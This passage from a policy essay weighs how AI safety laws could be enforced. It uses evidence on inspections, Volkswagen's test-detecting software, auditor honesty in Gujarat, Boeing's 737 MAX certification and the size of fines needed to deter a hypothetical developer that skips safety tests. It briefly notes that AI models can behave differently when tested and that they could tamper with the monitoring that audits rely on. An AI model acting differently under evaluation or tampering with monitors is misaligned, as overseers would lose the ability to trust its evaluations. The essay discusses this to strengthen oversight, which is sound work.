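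Researchers could avoid this problem in California, where the workplace safety agency chose some firms in dangerous industries at random for inspection between 1996 and 2006. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), the study on which the testimony was based, compared 409 of these firms with 409 others of similar size in the same industries and regions. It measured injuries using workers' compensation claims, because an inspection gives a firm no new reason to record those differently. Injuries fell by 9.4% at the inspected firms relative to the others (95% confidence interval about 2% to 18%), and the cost of injuries fell by 26% (about 8% to 51%). The decline lasted at least five years.

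The inspections had no detectable effect on jobs, sales, credit ratings or survival. By 2006, 4.4% of the inspected firms had closed, compared with 5.6% of the others. The employment estimate was precise enough to make a large loss of jobs unlikely, but the sales estimate was compatible with anything from an 8% fall to a 9% rise.

Levine described the study to Congress as a randomised trial, the "gold standard" of evidence. The Department of Labor reviewed the study and rated its evidence only as moderate. The inspection agency had chosen firms at random, but the researchers didn't know which firms had been eligible for selection, so they had to build the comparison group themselves.

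A later study of federal inspections didn't have this flaw. According to Arnold Ventures' *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections*, it followed 13,251 workplaces in OSHA's inspection lottery and found 3% fewer serious injuries over about four years at those drawn, a result that narrowly missed statistical significance. That figure understates the effect of a visit, because inspectors never reached a fifth of the workplaces drawn and later visited many that weren't drawn. Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, estimated that an actual inspection reduced serious injuries by 9% over five years. They also calculated that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by choosing better which workplaces to inspect.

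So inspections work, though modestly. Conditions in these studies were also favourable, because a missing saw guard is easy to see and injuries are common enough to count. An inspector at an AI company would have to look for dated test logs, records of computing use and the minutes of the meeting that approved the release. Two months of missing tests would leave a gap in those records, which the European Commission can now demand. But the inspector must know which model to ask about, and a company that expects the visit has time to prepare.

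### Volkswagen's test mode

Volkswagen started selling a new line of "clean diesel" cars in the United States with the 2009 models. US regulators measured exhaust by running a car on rollers in a laboratory, through a fixed and published sequence of speeds. Volkswagen's engine software could recognise the test from signs such as steering wheel position, speed and air pressure, and it used the full pollution controls only during the test. On the road, the cars gave off up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs.

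Laboratory tests missed Volkswagen's excess emissions for years. The non-profit International Council on Clean Transportation, hoping to show that diesel cars could be clean, eventually paid researchers at West Virginia University to measure three diesel cars' emissions on ordinary roads. The researchers reported in 2014 that one Volkswagen exceeded the limit by 15 to 35 times and another by 5 to 20 times, while a BMW mostly stayed within it.

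Volkswagen blamed technical faults and unusual driving conditions for more than a year. It recalled cars for a software update that was supposed to fix the problem, but Californian officials retested them and still found too much pollution. In August 2015 a Volkswagen employee, disobeying his superiors, told those officials that the cars treated their exhaust differently when they were being tested on rollers. By then the authorities were threatening to withhold approval for the 2016 models, and the company confessed in September. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software that did this. Volkswagen pleaded guilty to American criminal charges in 2017, and the affair has cost it more than €30 billion.

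The regulators had equipment, experts and legal powers, but they were using one test that the company knew in advance. Measuring the same cars in conditions the company hadn't prepared for exposed the breach. AI models can also behave differently when they are tested. AI examiners therefore need private tests, realistic conditions and some proof that the model they are examining is the one on sale.

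### Auditors in Gujarat

A third-party audit, in which an outside body examines a company's practices, saves the state the cost of employing inspectors. But in most industries, the company chooses and pays the auditor. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested how this affects the auditor's findings.

In 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat began requiring its more polluting plants to hire an auditor every year to measure their emissions and report to the state's pollution regulator. As safeguards, auditors needed a certificate, which they could lose for false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants paid on average about 24,000 rupees for an audit that would have cost around 40,000 to do properly at a typical textile plant, and some auditors were evidently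 skipping some measurements.

The researchers and the regulator took 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and put about half of them, chosen at random, under new rules:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor by lot, and the plant had to accept it.
- The auditor received a fixed 45,000 rupees from a common pool, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges measured a random 20% of the readings again without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
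- In the second year pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end, the engineers also checked a sample of plants under the old rules. Auditors had reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particles in smoke, but the engineers found that 59% exceeded it. Most of the auditors' figures were just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. Across all pollutants, 29% of readings under the old rules falsely showed compliance.

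The new rules cut such false readings by about 80%. Auditing firms that worked under both sets of rules at once reported more honestly under the new ones, so the improvement didn't come from replacing bad auditors with good ones. The plants also reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with the largest reductions at the dirtiest plants.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. Some false reporting continued. The regulator in Gujarat also already punished serious offenders, and had cut off the water or electricity of about a tenth of the plants in the year before the experiment. Honest audits might have achieved much less where the regulator ignored them.

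### Boeing's employees as certifiers

The tie between examiner and company was even closer for Boeing's 737 MAX. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which must approve every new aircraft design in the United States, authorises manufacturers' employees to do much of the checking on its behalf. A little over 40 FAA staff oversaw Boeing's unit of about 1,500 such employees. By November 2016 the FAA had handed that unit 79 of the 91 certification plans for the MAX.

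The MAX had new software, called MCAS, that pushed the plane's nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. It relied on one sensor at a time. During development, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds and let it move the tail about four times as far as first planned. The FAA staff who decided what pilots must learn didn't know about these changes, and the pilots' manual left MCAS out. In October 2018, a faulty sensor reading triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia, and in March 2019 the same thing happened on an Ethiopian Airlines flight. The two crashes killed 346 people.

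A committee of the House of Representatives reported in 2020 that Boeing had a warning in 2012, when one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond after the software activated by mistake in a simulator, and called the result catastrophic. Some of the Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA knew about this, but the committee found no evidence that they had told the agency. In an internal survey in 2016, 39% of the authorised employees who replied said they had felt undue pressure. These employees had the expertise a regulator needs, but Boeing paid their salaries and wanted the aircraft finished.

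In January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the United States, because two of its pilots had misled the regulator, the FAA, about MCAS. The department suspended the prosecution in return for $2.5 billion, of which $243.6 million was a criminal penalty and most of the rest went to airlines. In 2022 a jury acquitted the only individual charged, a former chief technical pilot.

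In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. That May the US Justice Department concluded that Boeing had broken its 2021 deferred prosecution agreement by failing to set up an adequate programme to prevent and detect fraud. Boeing agreed to plead guilty, but a judge rejected the deal. In 2025 the department agreed to drop the case in exchange for about $1.1 billion in fines, compensation and spending on safety. The judge dismissed the case that November, writing that he disagreed with the department's decision but had no power to stop it. Shareholders also sued Boeing's directors over their oversight of safety.

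Congress changed the system of delegation in December 2020. The FAA must now approve each manufacturer's employee who acts on its behalf, manufacturers must disclose more about safety-critical systems, and managers who interfere with these employees risk fines. An expert panel found in 2024 that Boeing could still retaliate against these employees through their pay. The FAA took over the final check of each new MAX from Boeing in 2019, and in September 2025 it began letting Boeing do the final checks again in alternate weeks.

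The reason for keeping delegation is mainly practical. The FAA's acting head told the Senate in 2019 that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion to do all the work itself. Overseeing the handful of frontier AI developers would take far fewer examiners, but governments have so far hired very few.

### Whistleblowers

Employees know things that no document contains, such as who cancelled a test and why. In a 2010 paper, Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Employees brought 17% of them to light, auditors 10% and the Securities and Exchange Commission, the financial regulator, 7%. In health care, where an employee who exposes a fraud on the government can claim a share of the money recovered, employees brought 41% to light.

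Whistleblowers are well placed to report skipped tests, since dozens of engineers would know about them. But engineers may suffer for speaking up. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. It dropped the practice when journalists exposed it. California later introduced protections against retaliation, but they offer no reward and give the strongest rights only to staff who work on risk. Khan adds that protection depends on how the law defines what an employee may report, and that OpenAI's federal proposal left "severe risk" undefined.

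Channels that are weak on their own can add up. If each of the four had a 20% chance of revealing the example developer's missing tests, and each failed independently of the others, the chance that at least one succeeded would be

1 − 0.8⁴ ≈ 59%

which is just above the 56% needed to make the $900 million fine a deterrent, if the authority always imposed it in full. With three channels the figure would be 49%. In practice they don't fail independently. A company that falsifies its test records misleads the inspector and the auditor together, which makes the employee who knows about the falsification especially valuable.

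### Proposals for auditing frontier AI

Illinois is the first American state to require outside audits of AI developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). From January 2028, any frontier developer with revenue above $500 million must hire an independent auditor every year to check its compliance, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*). New York's legislature had passed a similar requirement, but it was dropped from the RAISE Act during negotiations (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, *Show Your Work*, 2026).

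The Illinois auditors will mainly check whether a company follows its own framework, so a company that promises little in it will pass easily. What an auditor can find also depends on what they are allowed to see, and a company can meet a loosely worded audit requirement with a fairly shallow audit.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance so that readers of an audit know how far to trust it. The levels differ in how much access and time the auditor has, and in how much the auditor has to accept without checking. Several contributors work for organisations that assess AI models, and so would gain from more auditing.

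| Level | Access | Time | What it can still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Queries to several versions of one model, with safeguards on or off; some internal documents | Weeks to a few months | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2, moderate | Some of the model's inner workings; samples of training and test logs; records of decisions; interviews across the company | Months | Problems outside the samples; sophisticated fraud; secret training | $1 million or more |
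| 3, high | All models in full, including weights; any system, process or decision; continuous monitoring | Several years | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | All of this, plus tamper-evident records, checks on the hardware and unannounced visits by several independent teams | Continuous | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

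Brundage and colleagues stress that their cost estimates are very uncertain. They recommend the first level as a minimum for all frontier AI and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. A few reviews had reached the first level by the end of 2025, including the non-profit METR's review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models. The third and fourth levels still need technical research, and in January 2026 Brundage and colleagues did not expect them before 2027.

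For the developer in the example, the important step is from level 1 to level 2. At level 1, an auditor tries out the model for a few weeks and largely accepts the company's account of its own testing. At level 2, the auditor repeats a sample of the company's tests, reads the release checklist and asks staff in different departments what happened, so two months of missing tests would be difficult to hide. Even a $5 million audit would cost only 1% of what the developer gains by releasing early, so cost is a poor reason to stop at level 1.

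An accurate audit can still mislead if it covers the wrong thing. A company may have an unreleased model with fewer safeguards than the one it sells, or may protect its stored weights less well than its public service. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine the whole company, including its computing hardware and how it makes decisions. They also want findings to lapse when the facts behind them change, because developers alter their systems so often that a conclusion can be out of date within days or weeks.

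### Who licenses the auditors and who pays them

Jack Clark, later a co-founder of Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposed in 2019 that governments should license private regulators for AI. Each developer would have to buy the services of one. The government would set the results the regulators had to achieve and withdraw the licence of any that fell short. Competition would encourage the regulators to find better and cheaper methods, but it could also encourage them to be lenient, because a developer free to choose its regulator may look for an easy one, as the plants in Gujarat did.

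*Frontier AI Auditing* gives the state a similar role. Private firms would carry out the audits, and a supervisory body would accredit the firms, inspect their audits and withdraw accreditation from firms that audit badly. This body would be modelled on the board that has overseen the auditors of American listed companies since the collapse of the energy company Enron, whose auditor had approved misleading accounts. Brundage and colleagues prefer private auditors because governments struggle to hire specialists, and to avoid giving one institution too much power over AI.

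Khan doubts that such an industry is necessary. The US government uses certified private assessors to check the security of cloud services because there are too many services for officials to handle. But there are only about five frontier developers. Public examiners could start sooner, would take no fees from the companies and could work with classified information about weapons and cyberattacks.

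The small number of developers also makes it harder for private auditors to be independent. Rules in other fields often treat an auditor's independence as threatened when one client provides 10% or 15% of its fees. An auditor that specialises in frontier AI could hardly stay below that with only five possible clients. Illinois forbids the auditor and the developer to hold a financial interest in each other, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, but the developer still chooses the auditor. Gujarat's similar safeguards failed until someone other than the audited companies chose the auditors, paid them and checked their work.

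Brundage and colleagues list insurers, customers and an industry levy as alternative ways to pay for audits, but say the evidence is too thin to recommend one. They might have argued more strongly for the levy. A charge of 0.1% on the example developer's revenue would raise $30 million a year, enough to pay for several audits at the highest level. An authority could then assign auditors at random and have a second team repeat a fifth of their tests, provided the developer kept a copy of each model version. An auditor's judgement of a company's culture or decisions would be harder to re-check, because there is no instrument for measuring these like the ones the engineers used in Gujarat.

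### Expertise and secrecy

Companies can object that outsiders don't understand their systems well enough to judge them, and the small number of outside staff lends this some support. The European unit of 36 has to cover every developer of the most capable models sold in the EU. Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests models for the government, has over 100 technical staff and about £66 million a year, and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has substantially fewer resources, according to Brundage and colleagues. They estimate that specialist non-profits and government institutes together employ only a few hundred people on frontier AI. METR has between 21 and 50 staff, and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, has 15 to 20.

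OpenAI's federal proposal would require CAISI to evaluate the most capable models before release, but if CAISI missed the deadline, the developer could go ahead without penalty. A shortage of staff would therefore weaken the rule. Khan points out that the check would be weakest when the agency was busiest, and suggests giving it a limited extension instead. A draft House bill implied funding of about $100 million a year. Khan expects the main difficulty to be competing with AI companies' salaries, since most people with the right experience work at those companies.

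Small teams at the British and American institutes have nevertheless found safety problems that the companies had missed in models not yet released, and the developers then fixed them. An auditor can hire specialists for particular questions, such as biologists for weapons risks, while one lead firm is responsible for the whole audit. Former employees of AI companies have the scarcest knowledge, but they may also own shares in those companies and have friends there. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from owning shares in the company they examine and impose a waiting period on people who move between AI companies and auditors. If a long wait would exclude too many experts, recent employees could still do narrow technical tasks under someone else's direction.

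The second objection is that examiners would leak secrets. A copy of a model's weights would be worth a great deal to a rival or a foreign government, and an auditor who works for several developers could carry ideas from one to another. But companies already show confidential material to financial auditors, security testers and possible buyers. In a merger, for instance, a separate "clean team" may study the other side's secrets while staying out of commercial decisions. AI auditors could work on the developer's premises and computers, with different people examining different parts and penalties for disclosure.

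Some newer methods would let an auditor test a model without being able to copy it and without the developer seeing the tests. Anthropic and the British institute have tried one such system, but only with small models not in commercial use. For the largest models, companies still have to trust the people they let in. At least two frontier developers have had research secrets stolen, so their security needs outside examination too.

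## Fines and other penalties: when breaking the rule stops paying

Even an auditor with full access can't make a developer wait if the developer would still profit from breaking the rule after being caught. The penalty needed to deter a breach depends on how much the developer gains from it and on the chance of being caught. The economist Gary Becker set out this relation in 1968, and most later research on fines builds on his work.

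### The deterrence condition

Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, a reprint of the 1968 essay, assumed that people break the law when they expect to benefit more from doing so than from using their time and money in other ways. He therefore needed no special theory of the criminal mind. The same assumption fits a company weighing a release date against a fine.

Call the gain from a breach *g*, the detection probability *p* and the penalty *F*. The company is left with *g* − *F* if the authority penalises it and with *g* if not, so on average it makes

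*p* × (*g* − *F*) + (1 − *p*) × *g* = *g* − *p* × *F*

Breaking a rule is profitable as long as the gain, *g*, is greater than the expected penalty, *p* × *F*, where *p* is the probability of detection and *F* is the fine. To deter the breach, the fine must exceed *g* / *p*. If a developer gains $500 million by skipping its tests and has a 50% chance of being caught, the fine must be above $500 million / 0.5 = $1 billion. If the chance of being caught is 10%, the fine must be above $5 billion.

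Under the formula, a government could enforce the law cheaply by employing few inspectors, catching few offenders and punishing them very harshly. A 5% chance of a $10 billion fine costs the developer the same on average as a 50% chance of a $1 billion fine. But the two deter equally only if the company is indifferent to risk. A board that fears bankruptcy will worry more about the $10 billion fine, while a founder who likes to gamble will worry more about the 50% chance. Becker thought that most offenders were gamblers in this sense, because the crime statistics of his time suggested that a higher chance of conviction deterred people more than a harsher sentence. Researchers still disagree. *Certainty of Punishment*, a study of compliance with environmental law, cites work that supports him and experiments that found the opposite.

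Harsh penalties also have practical limits. A company can't pay more than it has, and Becker noted that judges and juries may be unwilling to convict when the punishment seems excessive. A regulator might likewise hesitate to ruin a company whose models run in hospitals and government offices, in which case raising the penalty *F* would lower the probability of punishment *p*.

An authority could also base the fine on the harm instead of the gain. Skipping the tests causes expected harm of $1 billion, so with *p* at 0.5 the fine would be $2 billion. The developer would then release early only if it gained more than its neighbours stood to lose. If skipping the tests added only a 0.3% chance of the accident, the fine would fall to $600 million. The developer would then release early and accept an expected penalty of $300 million, and society would be better off. But this fine depends on the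 size of the risk, which nobody can yet estimate precisely. To set a fine above the gain, the authority needs only the company's sales figures and a reasonable guess at *p*.

### What the penalties would cost the developer

The table shows the developer's average result from skipping the tests under several penalties, assuming a 50% chance of detection. Disgorgement is a court order to give up the profit made from unlawful conduct.

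| Penalty | Cost if penalised | Expected penalty | Average profit from the breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| One violation, capped at $1 million | $1 million | $0.5 million | $499.5 million |
| Twenty violations at $1 million each | $20 million | $10 million | $490 million |
| $1 million a day for 60 days | $60 million | $30 million | $470 million |
| Disgorgement alone | $500 million | $250 million | $250 million |
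| 3% of $30 billion revenue | $900 million | $450 million | $50 million |
| 3% of revenue plus disgorgement | $1.4 billion | $700 million | −$200 million |

With penalties capped at $1 million per violation, an attorney general would have to prove more than a thousand violations to make the breach unprofitable. A daily fine would have to be about $17 million to do the same. The European maximum fine is nearly enough, but it deters only if the chance of detection is above the 56% calculated earlier.

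Disgorgement alone can never deter a calculating company unless detection is certain, because a company that only has to return its gains when caught still profits whenever it isn't. Combining disgorgement with a fine reduces the fine needed. With *p* at 0.5, an additional fine of just over $500 million is enough, compared with $1 billion for a fine alone.

The calculation still leaves out reputation and time. If discovery also costs the company *R* in lost business, and it pays the fine *t* years later while earning a return *r* on the money, the breach pays when

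*g* > *p* × (*R* + *F* / (1 + *r*)ᵗ)

With a reputational loss of $200 million and immediate payment of the European fine, the expected cost is $550 million, so the developer waits. If the developer can delay payment for five years and earns 10% a year, the $900 million fine is worth about $559 million today. The expected cost then falls to $379 million, so releasing early is again more profitable than waiting.

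Europe calculates its ceiling from a company's worldwide revenue in the preceding financial year. OpenAI's revenue was about $13 billion in 2025, so its maximum fine in 2026 would have been roughly $390 million. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had revenue of just over $400 billion, mostly from advertising, and would have faced a ceiling of about $12 billion for the same breach. Using the previous year's revenue favours fast-growing companies. If the example developer had doubled its revenue from $15 billion to $30 billion within a year, its maximum fine would be $450 million, while its gain from releasing early would reflect the current year's sales. The American caps are very small for companies of this size, given that OpenAI took in $1 million about every forty minutes in 2025.

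### How one fine affects other companies

The most encouraging evidence for fines comes from American paper mills. Shimshack and Ward (2005), in *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance*, followed 217 large pulp, paper and paperboard mills, which had to report every month how much of two common pollutants they discharged into rivers. Between 1988 and 1996, regulators imposed only 24 fines for exceeding the limits, ranging from $500 to $600,000 and averaging $48,000.

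In the year after a fine, the probability of a violation fell by about two-thirds across the state. Mills that had not been fined improved almost as much as the one that had. The effect shrank to about 27% in the second year. Shimshack and Ward concluded that managers watch what happens to their neighbours and revise their opinion of the regulator. By comparison, an additional inspection had a small effect, and 44 formal orders and notices that carried no fine had no detectable effect.

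Violations were already rare, with about 98% of mills complying in an average month, so the two-thirds reduction was small in absolute terms. There were only 24 fines, so a few states that were getting stricter in other ways at the same time could have influenced the result. The mills also reported their own discharges, but employees who falsified the reports risked prison, and there was no sign in the figures that mills reported differently when an inspector was present. Wayne Gray and Jay Shimshack reviewed the wider research on environmental enforcement in 2011 and also found that inspections and penalties reduced violations, both at the plants that were inspected or penalized and at others.

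A similar effect among frontier developers is plausible, because there are few of them and they follow one another closely. Suppose a developer puts the detection probability at 20%. The European fine then has an expected cost of $180 million, and the company skips its tests. If it sees the Commission fine a rival and raises its estimate to 60%, the expected cost rises to $540 million and it waits. But a rival's fine changes only the estimate of *p*, and even certain detection wouldn't make a $1 million penalty outweigh a $500 million gain. The mills' fines were also small, but exceeding a discharge limit for a month probably didn't save them much.

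### How much reputation adds

A company that breaks safety rules may lose customers as well as pay a fine, and that loss could deter violations even when the fine is low. Economists estimate the loss by measuring how far the company's market value falls, relative to the stock market, when news of a violation appears, then subtracting fines, damages and clean-up costs. The remainder is investors' estimate of lost future business.

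Companies caught polluting lose little through reputation beyond what they lose through legal penalties. Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, found that violators lost a significant amount of market value, but about as much as the legal penalties would explain. Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019), in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, reproduced the result and again found no significant reputational loss in more recent cases. By contrast, Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008) estimated that companies caught defrauding investors by falsifying their accounts lost more than seven times as much through reputation as through legal penalties.

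The contrast fits Trout's argument that markets do little to punish harm to outsiders. For an AI developer, *R* could be large if skipping tests exposed customers' data, but close to zero if the skipped tests concerned help with biological weapons. The fine would then have to provide nearly all the deterrence for the catastrophic risks that the new laws address. These studies cover ordinary violations, though, and a company blamed for a catastrophe might fare much worse.

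### When a fine becomes a price

Small fines can make matters worse. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, where a teacher had to stay behind when parents arrived after closing time. For the first four weeks, the researchers only counted late parents. Then six randomly chosen centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels, a little under $3, for arriving at least ten minutes late. The centres withdrew the fine after twelve weeks.

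Before the fine, the six centres averaged about eight late arrivals each per week. The average rose to about sixteen during the fine and was nearly nineteen in the four weeks after it ended. The four centres without a fine started at ten a week and fell gradually to about eight.

Gneezy and Rustichini's main explanation is that the fine taught parents how lateness would be punished. Before the fine, they did not know what would happen if they were late too often, and the owner might even have expelled their child. Afterwards they knew that the worst penalty was 10 shekels, and they still knew this once the fine had ended. Parents may also have stopped feeling obliged to the teacher and started to see themselves as paying for extra childcare.

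The effect is far from universal. In surveys that described the same situation, people said a fine would make them more punctual. When a French city introduced fines for late parents, lateness fell. The city had also explained how delays affected the staff, tied the fine to the length of the delay and the parents' income, and kept expulsion as a last resort. Gneezy and Rustichini themselves thought a very large fine might well deter everyone.

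Few people expect a company's board to feel guilty about breaking a rule, as a parent might, but the point about information still applies. Before a safety law exists, a developer that considers skipping tests has to allow for public anger, lawsuits and unpredictable political reactions. A statute with a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation puts a figure on one of those risks. Company lawyers might treat that sum as a cost of early release, especially if paying it closes the matter. A penalty that rises with revenue and with each repeat violation, backed by the power to take the product off the market, looks less like a price and more like the French scheme.

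### The $5 billion penalty on Facebook

In 2019 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, imposed a large fine on Facebook. The FTC had accused the company in 2011 of deceiving users about who could see their data. Facebook settled, and a 2012 order required it to stop misrepresenting its privacy practices, run a privacy programme and hire an outside assessor to review the programme every two years.

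According to the FTC (2019), Facebook kept sharing the data of users' friends with outside app developers, even when those friends had chosen stricter settings. Four months after the order became final, it removed a notice about this from its main privacy page. In April 2014 it announced that it would end the practice, but it gave developers of existing apps another year, and some kept their access until 2018. It also collected phone numbers for account security and used them for advertising. It often based its enforcement of its own rules against app developers on how much money it made from them.

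The outside assessor, PricewaterhouseCoopers, was reviewing the privacy programme during these years. The FTC did not open its investigation until March 2018, after journalists revealed that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had harvested data on millions of users through a personality quiz.

The July 2019 settlement imposed a $5 billion penalty and a new twenty-year order. Facebook had to set up a privacy committee of independent directors, review the privacy risks of each new product before launch, and report within 30 days any incident that compromised the data of 500 or more users. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had to certify compliance every quarter and could face civil and criminal penalties for a false statement. In return, as Linebaugh (2019) explains in *Facebook’s $5 Billion Privacy Settlement with the Federal Trade Commission*, the FTC agreed to resolve any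 allegations that Facebook or its officers had violated the earlier order.

The commissioners approved the deal by three votes to two. Simons, Phillips and Wilson (2019), in *Statement of Chairman Joe Simons*, defended it for the majority. They pointed out that the penalty was about 9% of Facebook's 2018 revenue and 23% of its profit, and argued that no court would have awarded nearly as much. Their best example was Dish Network, a satellite television company that had broken telemarketing rules. The highest penalty per violation, multiplied by the number of violations, came to more than $727 billion, but the court awarded $168 million. Judges also consider the company's good or bad faith, the injury to the public and the company's ability to pay, and they rarely award close to the maximum. Counting each skipped test as a separate violation may therefore not make up for California's low cap.

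Chopra (2019), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Rohit Chopra*, objected that the majority had cited no analysis of what Facebook gained from its violations. He noted that the FTC's 2012 penalty against Google was more than five times the company's unjust gains. He also thought the order left the incentive unchanged, because Facebook could still decide how much data to collect "as long as it creates a paper trail". The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a think tank that favours deregulation, however, argued in *Facebook’s $5 Billion Privacy Fine Almost Certainly Too High* that Facebook was highly unlikely to have earned anything close to $5 billion from the alleged misconduct.

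By Becker's condition, if Facebook had an even chance of escaping detection, a $5 billion penalty would deter any breach worth less than $2.5 billion. That is about 4.5% of its revenue in 2018 alone, and the violations went on for years. Whether they brought in that much depends on how many users would have withheld their data or left if Facebook had told them the truth, and neither side of the disagreement produced an estimate. A court that wanted to strip the example developer of its $500 million would have the same difficulty, because it would have to work out what the company would have sold if it had waited two months.

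Chopra recalled in The Regulatory Review's *Lessons from the FTC's Facebook Saga* (2022) that Facebook's share price jumped when the settlement was announced. Investors already expected a multibillion-dollar penalty and were probably relieved that the restrictions on the business were light, so the jump is weaker evidence that the fine was too small than critics often claim. Later events are stronger evidence against the settlement. Facebook's revenue more than doubled between 2018 and 2021. In May 2023 the FTC alleged that the company, by then called Meta, had also failed to comply fully with the new order, and proposed to bar it from profiting from the data of users under 18. Meta rejected the allegations and challenged the FTC's authority in court.

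Chopra had listed forfeiture of unlawful profits among the options the FTC passed over. In 2021, the Supreme Court ruled that the provision of the FTC Act the agency had usually used to seek forfeiture did not allow it. States have their own laws, and California has demanded OpenAI's profits in one of the first cases against an AI developer.

### Fines imposed and fines collected

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has allowed fines of up to 4% of worldwide turnover since 2018, a higher ceiling than the AI Act sets for developers of general-purpose models. Ireland's Data Protection Commission supervises Meta, Google and TikTok because their European headquarters are there. By 2025 it had imposed more than €3 billion in fines but had collected about €20 million.

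Most of the difference is due to appeals. The Irish regulator can't collect a fine until a court has confirmed it, and the large companies contest theirs. Meta went to court over its €1.2 billion fine of May 2023, the largest under the GDPR up to then. Luxembourg's regulator fined Amazon €746 million in July 2021, and the first court to hear Amazon's challenge didn't rule until March 2025. The companies may eventually have to pay, but they can use the money until then. With a five-year wait, the European fine would deter the example developer only if the probability of detection were at least about 89%, up from 56%.

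Regulators can also reduce fines before imposing them. In July 2019 Britain's data protection authority announced that it intended to fine British Airways £183 million for a data breach. The FTC included this proposed fine in its chart of the world's largest privacy penalties when it announced the Facebook settlement. Fifteen months later, after hearing the company's arguments and taking some account of the pandemic, the British authority fined the airline £20 million.

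Fines under the AI Act should be easier to collect, because the European Commission imposes them itself. Under EU budget rules, companies that appeal against the Commission's competition fines normally have to pay provisionally or provide a bank guarantee, and the same rules should cover AI developers. That removes much of the benefit of delay, though the Commission can still reduce a fine before issuing its decision, and the courts can reduce it afterwards.

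### Orders to stop or change conduct

To set a fine that deters a company, an authority has to estimate how much the company would gain by breaking the rule and how likely it is to be caught. An order to withdraw the model until the company has finished its tests requires neither estimate. The order also comes sooner. A fine imposed three years after release does not reduce the extra 1% risk during those years, while an order in the first week could remove most of it. A company that has paid a fine may also decide to break the rule again and pay the next one, but defying an order exposes it to much heavier sanctions.

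Orders can also change the incentive behind the breach. Chopra wanted limits on how Facebook collected and used data, because its advertising business profited from collecting as much as possible. The Federal Reserve took a similar approach when it limited Wells Fargo's growth. An authority might require an AI developer's head of testing to approve every release, or bar the company from selling a new model until outside evaluators have repeated its tests.

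We can learn little from the paper mills about orders that halt sales. Orders without fines had no detectable effect there, but most of those orders and notices only required a mill to respect a limit that already applied to it, and the mill could keep running in the meantime. The results do suggest that an order has little effect when there is no consequence for ignoring it.

American authorities may find strong orders hard to obtain. Simons and his colleagues argued that a court would have ordered Facebook only to remedy the violations proved in the case, and would not have redesigned its board. They obtained the board changes by negotiation, and gave up claims in exchange. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* sets only monetary penalties for violations of SB 53. The European Commission can take a model off the market, which may worry developers more than its fines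 do.

A mistaken order also does more harm to everyone else than a mistaken fine. Becker pointed out that a fine is mostly a transfer, since the treasury gains what the company loses. If the Commission took a safe model off the market for two months, the developer would lose sales, customers would lose a tool they relied on, and nobody would receive anything in return. That is a reason to keep such orders short and open to quick appeal, and to reserve them for breaches that leave a serious risk in place. Some withdrawals would also come too late, because anyone can keep a copy of a model once its developer has published the weights.

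### Penalties and candour

Severe penalties may discourage companies from looking for problems or admitting to them. If an incident report can lead to a fine of hundreds of millions of dollars, lawyers will want to approve every sentence, and engineers will avoid putting their doubts in writing. Authorities would then lose their easiest source of information.

The arithmetic supports this worry. Suppose the fine for skipping tests is $1.2 billion and the authority has a 50% chance of discovering the breach unaided. A company that confesses pays $1.2 billion for certain, while one that keeps quiet faces an expected penalty of $600 million, so it will keep quiet. But the authority can offer a lower fine, such as $550 million, to companies that report themselves. Confessing is then cheaper than silence, and skipping the tests still costs more than the $500 million it brings in. Louis Kaplow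 and Steven Shavell showed in 1994 that this works in general. Shimshack and Ward summarise the result as showing that offenders can be induced to report themselves with hardly any loss of deterrence.

An authority can also punish concealment separately, which can make companies more candid, as OSHA's fines for poor record-keeping apparently did in the 1980s. Under SB 53, the maximum penalty is $1 million both for failing to report an incident and for breaching the company's own framework. A company whose report would reveal such a breach could therefore pay $1 million if it reports, or $2 million if it stays silent and the authority finds out. At these maximums, staying silent has the lower expected cost if the chance of detection is below 50%. The sums are so small that the company would probably base its decision on the potential embarrassment instead.

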